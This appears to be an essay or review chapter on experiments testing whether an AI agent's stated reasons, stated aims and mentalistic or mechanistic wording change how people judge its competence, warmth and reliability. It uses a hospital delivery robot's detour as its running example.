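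### Do reasons make an agent seem more capable?

Some experiments on what people infer from an agent's reasons record ratings, such as how intelligent the agent seems. Others record behavior, such as whether people bet on the agent or accept its answers. Neither shows that an inference is wrong unless the researchers also know how capable the agent is.

In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether explaining an AI assistant's output makes people rate the assistant as more intelligent. They showed 270 American Reddit users a discussion of COVID-19 vaccines beside a panel from the assistant, which contained either a summary alone or a summary, topic tags and a fact-check. For half the participants, the panel also briefly explained why the assistant had produced this output. Three quarters of those who got the explanation noticed it, but they rated the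 assistant no more intelligent than the others did (a standardized effect of −0.02). The experiment was large enough to rule out a big effect but not a small one. It tested only one brief explanation, and participants had little opportunity to see whether the assistant was any good.

In *Explain yourself!*, Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues (2022) also measured behavior. They showed 92 people clips of two simulated robots playing a complicated version of tic-tac-toe, and had them bet on the winner after each clip. Both robots used the same trained policy, so neither was the better player. In two of the three groups, one robot gave a reason for each move, such as that it had blocked its opponent, while the other only announced its moves.

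The robot that gave reasons seemed more humanlike (12.4 points on a questionnaire, compared with 11.0) and more lively, but not more competent or intelligent. It attracted 90 of the 183 bets in those two groups, almost half, so people did not make the error that critics worry about. The robot that gave reasons also talked more, which may be enough to explain why it seemed livelier.

The content of an agent's reasons may matter more than whether it gives any. In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) had 60 people explain their moves aloud while playing Frogger, a video game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. They then trained a network on more than 2,000 of these explanations to produce similar ones for any move. One version received only the squares around the frog, which is all a reinforcement-learning agent needs to play well. The other received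 the whole board. For the same step to the right, the first version might produce an explanation about nearby cars, and the second one about moving to the center to have more time to react.

When 65 people compared the two styles, 48 said the whole-board explanations made them more confident in the agent's ability, and 15 chose the other style. Participants remarked that the whole-board explanations seemed to involve thinking ahead. But both styles accompanied the same moves, so the difference in confidence could not reflect a difference in how well the agent played. Human players had made the moves, and a network that had learned how people talk about the game had supplied the foresight in the explanations.

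This result is compatible with the failure to find an effect on bets. Ehsan and colleagues asked people which of two explanations inspired more confidence, which encourages them to find a difference. People who bet on a game can also look at the board. Reasons that suggest foresight probably affect judgments of competence when people have little other evidence, but this experiment doesn't show that anyone would rely on the agent more.

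### Does a stated aim make an agent seem kind?

The closest evidence about character comes from an experiment on chatbots. In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), 234 people described a bad habit and a difficult feeling to a chatbot and received short advice about each. Before the advice appeared, some participants saw a "thinking" panel for five seconds. In one version, the chatbot stated that it aimed to be supportive and empathetic, and in another that it aimed to draw on expert knowledge. The researchers generated the advice with the same prompt in every condition, so the stated aim did not affect it.

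Participants who saw the supportive aim rated the chatbot's warmth at 4.71 out of 7, compared with 4.01 from those who saw no thinking. They also rated its empathy about ten points higher on a 100-point scale. Seeing the expertise aim raised ratings of understanding and trust from 62 to 72. It did not significantly raise ratings of competence, although the paper's introduction describes this chatbot as seeming competent.

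Someone who rates a chatbot as warm may just be describing its tone, not forming a false belief about its character. But some participants drew conclusions beyond tone. One said they could "trust that it was taking its time to answer me seriously", although the pause was a fixed five seconds. Another expected more empathetic and personal advice because of the chatbot's stated aims, and was disappointed within seconds. Others found the supportive statements fake or patronizing, so people do not always take them at face value.

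An earlier experiment with robots, *Rationalization* (2017), drew similar comments. One participant said a robot that gave reasons "felt like a friend rather than a robot", while another complained that it talked too much. In the Reddit experiment, people who saw the assistant as more like a person were more likely to think it had their interests in mind, even after the researchers controlled for how intelligent it seemed. They were no more likely to think it able or honest. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a humanlike manner affects people's view of an agent's motives more than their view of its skill.

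### From a chosen goal to feelings

People who believe that an agent chooses its own goals may also credit it with many other qualities. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, described an imaginary workplace assistant called Corion to 254 Americans. Half were told that Corion could turn itself on, act independently and change its goals. In an example, it turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room and decided to read about wind and heat instead of doing calculations. The other participants were told that it could do none of these things.

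On scales from 0 to 100, participants who read about the independent Corion rated its sentience (its capacity to sense and feel) about 30 points higher than the others did, and its mind (both thinking and feeling) about 28 points higher. They also considered AI in general slightly more harmful, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. In a second experiment, with 256 people, describing Corion as able to feel raised ratings of its autonomy by about 37 points, although participants read nothing about whether it could set its own goals.

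Some of the increase in perceived sentience may have been reasonable, because the sentience scale included perceiving with senses as well as feeling pain, and an assistant that turns itself on when the temperature drops must have some way of detecting temperature. But choosing what to read is not evidence that an assistant can feel pain.

Corion gave no reasons, and the researchers told participants whether it chose its goals. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would take "I wanted to reach the ward" as a sign that an agent chose its goal, only what they may infer if they did take it that way. To test the other half of intent, researchers would have to let an agent state a goal, ask people what it would do in a new setting, and then see what it does there.

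### Confidence and accuracy

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then asked them to predict its answer to a related question. They predicted first without seeing GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, and then after seeing it. With the explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent.

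Hong and Roth present this as evidence that explanations help, and for some questions they did. If the explanation stated a rule that also covered the new question, participants could apply it. But a vivid detail could mislead them. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would call police officers' work dangerous. Across all the questions, the gain in confidence was far out of proportion to the gain in accuracy. Anyone who expects an agent to act on its stated reasons in other situations could make the same mistake.

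Explanations can also affect whether people accept a wrong answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates difficult mathematics and science problems with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. The last column below, the difference between the two percentages, measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones.

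| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues' own figures don't support their conclusion that the model's reasoning was persuasive but not informative. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, so it did help them. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, and that increase was roughly four answers out of about 100 per condition, which could easily be due to chance.

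Participants made a clearer error about where the explanations came from. They rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83 percent of cases, compared with 56.5 percent for the full reasoning. But a different model, which had no part in solving the problem, wrote the one-sided argument afterwards. People can evidently find a reason that only defends an action more revealing than the notes the agent produced while working towards it, though those notes may be incomplete too.

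In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), too, people's preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. Fifty people examined a model's reasoning in six formats, some of it with a planted error. They preferred reasoning laid out as a plan or a series of smaller problems, but a plain sequence of steps helped them more in finding the errors. With the formats they preferred, they more often judged correct reasoning to be wrong, and they had high trust in the reasoning but little willingness to check it.

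### Would it be better to give no reasons?

Leaving out an agent's reasons may not prevent wrong inferences, because people can infer a mind anyway. Viewers saw Heider and Simmel's triangle as a bully, though it gave no reasons. In the tic-tac-toe experiment, a third group watched two robots that only announced their moves, and placed 57 of its 93 bets on the red one, although the blue one was just as good. The red robot's color, voice or position may have made the difference.

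People also draw wrong inferences when an agent gives technical data instead of reasons. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) describes a robot that displayed its Q-values, or estimates of future reward, to explain its actions. People with a background in AI associated the numbers with logical thinking, even when they couldn't fully understand them. People without that background took their own failure to understand the numbers as a sign that the robot was intelligent. A nurse who hears that the planner raised a path's cost to 200 might likewise be impressed by the number without learning much from it.

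These examples show that people can also misjudge an agent that gives no explanation or only numbers, but they don't show that giving reasons adds no errors. The robot that gave reasons still seemed more humanlike than the one that didn't, and the chatbot with a supportive aim still seemed warmer. Designers whose agents give reasons therefore need evidence that those reasons correct more false beliefs than they create.

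*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that, for every model tested, the model's explanations of its own answers helped other models predict its answers to related questions. This suggests that the explanations contain useful information about later behavior. It is less certain that people can use this information, since the 28 participants' accuracy improved so little. AI judges in the same study gained about 15 to 30 percentage points from the explanations, but they could apparently decline to guess, so some of the gain may have come from answering more often.

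Seeing more of an agent's reasoning can also reveal its weaknesses. Users of *ReTrace* (2025), a tool that displays a model's long reasoning as an organized diagram, noticed how often the model repeated itself. One had not realized how much time it spent re-evaluating its work. These comments don't show whether users judged the model more accurately.

The best evidence of correction comes from people who read arguments for and against an answer. They accepted the fewest wrong answers, about seven in a hundred fewer than people who saw the answer alone, and still accepted more of the right ones. But another model wrote these arguments afterwards, so they were not the reasons on which DeepSeek R1 had acted. The arguments probably helped by giving people specific grounds for doubt. An accurate reason could do the same if it included the limits of what the agent had registered.

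The delivery robot could tell the nurse, "My scanner found something filling most of the corridor, but I can't tell what it is." This is still a reason for taking the long route. It also corrects the assumption that the robot would have recognized a patient on the floor, and gives the nurse a good reason to go and look.

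## Does mentalistic or mechanistic wording change how people judge an agent?

The same reason can be worded in very different ways. For example, a nurse who asks why the delivery robot took the long route might hear any of these explanations.

| Version | Explanation | Verbs | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person mentalistic | "I thought the usual corridor was blocked, so I took the long route because I wanted to be on time." | Mental | "I" |
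| Third-person mentalistic | "The robot thought the usual corridor was blocked, so it took the long route because it wanted to be on time." | Mental | The robot |
| Goal-directed | "The robot's map showed the usual corridor as blocked, so it took the long route in order to be on time." | Not mental | The robot |
| Mechanistic | "The map entry for the usual corridor was 'blocked', so the planner returned the long route, which met the arrival deadline." | Not mental | The planner |

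The two mentalistic versions differ only in their pronouns and the noun "robot". The goal-directed version drops "thought" and "wanted" but still presents the robot as acting for a purpose. The mechanistic version leaves out the robot and describes a part of its software producing the route. If nurses reacted differently to the first-person and mechanistic versions, we couldn't tell whether the pronoun, the verbs or the actor caused the difference.

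Keeping the content the same across versions takes some care. If the goal-directed version included "because the usual corridor was blocked", the speaker would be asserting that the corridor really was blocked. Malle and colleagues make this point about explanations that drop the mental verb. The goal-directed version mentions the map to avoid that assertion.

Only the robot can give the first-person version, while a technician or a journalist could give the others. Most experiments on wording study either texts about AI or what AI systems say about themselves. Results for one may not hold for the other, because someone reading an article forms an opinion of a technology, while a nurse listening to a robot has to decide whether to believe it.

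### Does wording matter in texts about AI?

Critics of anthropomorphic language argue that it leads the public to overestimate AI. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly with 815 Americans without a computing background. Each participant read three articles, seven or eight pages in all, and answered questions about AI before and after.

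Some participants read about large language models and others about recommendation systems, which suggest things to buy or watch. The researchers edited each set of articles into an anthropomorphic version and a non-anthropomorphic one. For example, the anthropomorphic version states that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other refers to "the mechanisms behind them". To make a text less anthropomorphic, they replaced verbs associated with humans, presented the AI as a tool that people use, or both. By their standard, even the goal-directed explanation of the detour would count as anthropomorphic, because it presents the robot as the one acting.

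Another 97 of the 815 participants read unedited articles about the dangers of AI, to check that a single reading session could change people's views at all. The table shows the average changes on two of the 13 measures, both on five-point scales.

| Articles | View of AI's effect on society | Confidence in AI safety testing |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, anthropomorphic | +0.13 | +0.18 |
| Language models, non-anthropomorphic | +0.13 | +0.27 |
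| Recommendation systems, anthropomorphic | +0.10 | +0.16 |
| Recommendation systems, non-anthropomorphic | +0.05 | +0.13 |
| Dangers of AI | −0.40 | −0.32 |

The articles about dangers clearly changed people's views, while the wording of the other articles made little difference. Wording also had no clear effect on the remaining measures, which covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of AI, and whether AI will replace human workers.

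The articles about dangers probably made readers more worried about losing control of AI than they would otherwise have been, so the experiment may be more sensitive than the researchers' own check suggests. The researchers found no clear effect on these fears, because agreement with statements about losing control fell by 0.14 after people read the articles. But the statements in the second survey were more extreme, and included the claim that humans may become unable to turn advanced AI off. Among people who read the other articles, agreement fell by more, between 0.29 and 0.75.

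### How strong is the evidence for no effect?

An experiment can fail to find an effect because there is none or because it was too imprecise to detect one. To distinguish these possibilities, Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. Here, the hypotheses were that wording has no effect and that it has some effect, whose likely sizes follow a bell curve centered on zero. The researchers set the standard deviation of this curve, τ, to one-eighth of each scale's range, which is half a point on a five-point scale.

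For views of AI's effect on society, the combined data from both technologies were 8.2 times as probable if wording had no effect as if it had one. Hou and colleagues count a ratio above 3 as moderate evidence and above 10 as strong evidence. On 12 of the 13 measures, the ratio in favor of no effect was between 3.8 and 9.2. The exception was whether AI will be as good as human teachers, where the ratio of 1.8 was inconclusive.

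These ratios depend on how large an effect the researchers expected. When the measured difference is close to zero, the ratio in favor of no effect is about

√(1 + τ²/s²),

where *s* is the standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in the difference. A larger τ therefore makes the same data look like stronger evidence for no effect. One measure was how responsible participants held developers for harm after reading about language models. With the original τ of 0.25 for this scale, the ratio was 4.9. Halving τ reduced it to 2.6, which counts as inconclusive.

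Half a point would be a large effect for a change in wording, since even the articles about dangers changed views of AI's effect on society by only 0.40 points. The Bayes factors are good evidence against an effect of half a point, but weaker evidence against one of a tenth of a point. Based on a calculation from the published figures, wording probably changed this measure by no more than about 0.15 points in either direction.

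Small effects could still add up over years of reading about AI, which the researchers couldn't test in one session. They also changed verbs and actors together, so they couldn't measure the effect of either alone. Most importantly for explanations, they asked about AI in general, and a reader could come to believe that language models think without changing their mind about whether AI will replace doctors.

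In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 people to watch no video or a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated how far such models have 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 2.76 after the companion video and 2.40 in the other groups. The videos about machines and tools did not detectably change the ratings.

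This seems to conflict with the results of Hou and colleagues, but the companion video changed more than the wording. It suggested that language models could genuinely connect with people, which is a claim about what they can do. In a second experiment, with 604 people, the videos had little effect on how much participants relied on a language model's answers to factual questions, except that those who had watched the machine video relied less on answers that contained inconsistencies. This is some evidence that learning how a system works makes people more alert to its errors.

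### Product descriptions and labels

Wording also had little overall effect on which products people said they would trust. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024), 954 people chose between pairs of imaginary products, such as two personal assistants. Each pair had one anthropomorphic description and one non-anthropomorphic description, randomly assigned to the two products. When asked which product they would trust for their own use, participants chose the one described anthropomorphically 2,544 times out of 4,985, or 51 percent.

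In the first of two studies, people seemed to prefer products whose descriptions used verbs of thinking and knowing, but those products were all recommendation systems and personal assistants. When the second study used such verbs for tutoring and shopping apps, the preference disappeared. People still preferred anthropomorphic descriptions of the recommendation systems and assistants, although these now used verbs of action. The type of product therefore seems to have mattered more than the type of verb.

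The comparison may not have been sensitive enough to detect a small effect, because the two products in a pair did different things. One participant explained a choice by saying they trusted AI "more to transport goods than people". Someone with a view that strong may pay little attention to the verbs.

In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, Dorsch and Deroy (2025) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars, changing only the label and its definition. Participants then judged three scenarios. Average blame for the AI was almost identical, at 3.50 in the "trustworthy" group and 3.52 in the "reliable" group on a five-point scale. The "trustworthy" group agreed more that AI in cars cares about people's well-being, but they had just read that trustworthy AI "should care about ethical norms", so they may have been repeating the guidelines.

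Wording can affect blame when it describes a particular machine in a particular event. For example, people blamed an "autonomous robot" more than a "machine" for an accident. But "autonomous" also gives readers information about how much control the device had, so the two descriptions differed in content as well as style. In all these studies, wording mattered most when it also gave people new information.

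### Does it matter how the agent refers to itself?

Chatbot designers often debate whether a system should call itself "I". In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this choice with 2,165 Americans, who put 20 prepared questions to an imitation language model. Its answers began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found", and came as text alone or with a synthetic voice.

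The pronoun had no overall effect on how humanlike or trustworthy the system seemed, or on how accurate people thought its answers were. It did affect ratings for two of the five topics. When the system used "I", people rated its answers about medication as more accurate and less risky to rely on, but its answers about careers as less accurate and riskier. The paper's abstract includes only the favorable result, for medication. Because the effect reversed between topics, it is a poor basis for predicting how a nurse would react to a robot, even if her work involves medication.

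The voice had a more consistent effect. It made the system seem more humanlike, though by less than a point on a 25-point scale, and made its answers seem more accurate. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) also reports an effect of speech but no general effect of "I", in a study of 1,530 adults. Giving a robot a voice may therefore matter more than whether it says "I" or "the robot".

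Pronouns might matter more when the system expresses doubt. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight difficult medical questions, and most of the participants had help from an imaginary AI search engine. Half its answers were wrong. Some participants saw half the answers begin with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", while others saw an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so the hedges didn't indicate which answers were wrong.

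| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Willingness to use it (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | – | 74.2% | – |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and improved accuracy compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges produced smaller changes that could have been due to chance. The two types of hedge did not differ significantly on either measure, but people were less willing to use the system with first-person hedges than with impersonal ones. First-person hedges didn't make the system seem more humanlike, so people were probably responding to the doubt it expressed and not to any impression of a mind.

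Doubt helped here because the AI was wrong half the time and participants could look things up. If the AI had nearly always been right, random hedges might have made participants less accurate and would have wasted some of their time.

A mental verb can also express confidence, as "knows" does by committing the speaker to being right. Kim and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Zhang and others with an AI adviser called ShapeBot. Users' reliance on it differed between "I think" and "ShapeBot thinks", and also between "ShapeBot thinks" and "ShapeBot knows". The second difference can't come from whether the wording was mentalistic, because "thinks" and "knows" are both mental verbs.

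A nurse may be more cautious if an agent says "I thought the corridor was blocked" than if it says "the map entry was 'blocked'", because "thought" suggests that the agent could be wrong. If so, the mentalistic wording would lead to less misplaced trust than the mechanistic wording, contrary to what critics expect.

None of these experiments compares mental and mechanistic verbs in an agent's explanation of its own action. A suitable experiment would give each of the four explanations of the detour to a separate group of nurses, then test how well each group predicts the robot's behavior.

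### The case for avoiding mental verbs

Some critics would stop using mental language for AI altogether. Inie and colleagues replace even the term "AI" with "probabilistic automation", partly because they worry that humanlike descriptions obscure who is accountable when something goes wrong. The evidence so far gives little reason to think that changing verbs alone would change public opinion much. But a writer can still avoid "thought" when it is inaccurate for a particular system, whether or not it misleads readers.

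Mechanistic explanations can also teach people how a machine works. In *Why robots should be technical* (2020), Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues report an online study in which explaining technical concepts improved people's understanding of a robot. They argue that robots designed to imitate humans may make it harder for users to anticipate what the robots can do.

Many people also object to machines that claim to have feelings. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) cites a survey by the UK AI Security Institute in which 61 percent of participants thought it wrong for a chatbot to express emotions and 19 percent thought it acceptable. Participants were less decided about chatbots expressing beliefs and preferences, but still leaned toward finding it unacceptable. This suggests that "I was worried about being late" would bother more people than "I thought the corridor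 was blocked".

The main drawback of mechanistic wording is that it can hide what the agent was trying to do. Suppose the technician shortens the explanation to "the planner returned route B because corridor A had a cost of 200". This is accurate, but the nurse can't tell from it that the robot went the long way to be on time. Even if she doesn't need the medication until evening, she has no reason to think that a later deadline would keep the robot out of the side corridor. She might move the cart, change nothing, or call an engineer even though the robot is working as intended.

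Designers can avoid this without mental verbs by naming the people whose purpose the machine serves. From "The hospital set the robot to put punctuality above distance," the nurse learns both why the robot took the detour and whom to ask for a change. Similarly, in Hou and colleagues' less anthropomorphic text about recommendation systems, companies use the systems to influence what people buy, while in the other version the systems themselves influence people. But the wording had no detectable effect on how much readers held developers responsible for harm. Naming the company gives people useful information, but they may not apply it to a different case.

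### Mental verbs with stated limits

Another option is to keep the familiar verbs but say what they don't imply. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) supports keeping the verbs, because it argues that giving people a coherent understanding of an AI's behavior is a separate goal from settling whether the AI really has mental states. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, support adding the clarification, since they want descriptions of AI to specify which capacities a system has demonstrated.

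The robot could explain, "I thought the corridor was blocked, but my scanner can't tell a cart from a person." A designer could include the same limit in a mechanistic explanation, so including it isn't in itself a reason to use mental verbs.

Stating limits makes explanations longer and corrects only the misunderstandings the designer anticipated. The nurse can't tell from the sentence about the scanner whether the robot will remember the cart tomorrow. Repeated disclaimers may also put people off a system that works well, as frequent first-person hedges did in the medical experiment. Hospitals could reduce the repetition by explaining permanent limits during training and having the robot mention only those relevant to the event.

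### Matching the wording to the listener

People want different things from an explanation. According to *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, users ask about a robot's beliefs and preferences, how it made a decision, what it will do next, and which algorithms it runs. A technician looking for a fault needs the route costs, while a nurse waiting for medication mostly needs to know what is blocking the robot and when it will arrive.

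*Humanizing Machines* (2025) recommends matching humanlike language to the task and audience, measuring how much of it a system uses, and testing it in different cultures. It gives the example of "maybe", which Americans hear as polite but Koreans hear as evasive. It also warns that humanlike language raises expectations, so a failure can make users angrier.

This policy requires designers to test each version on the people who will hear it, which is expensive. It also leaves open what a good match should achieve. A company might choose wording that makes people buy more or complain less, even when wording that helps users notice mistakes would serve them better. If the nurse hears that the robot "wanted to be on time" while the technician hears about a cost of 200, they may not realize they are discussing the same event.

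For the detour, the goal-directed version seems the best default. From it, the nurse can learn the robot's purpose and what its map showed, and the technician can find the relevant map entry. The robot could give the route costs to anyone who asks. Replacing "its map showed" with "it thought" would probably do little harm, but the nurse needs more than "the planner returned the long route" if she has to decide whether the delivery can wait.
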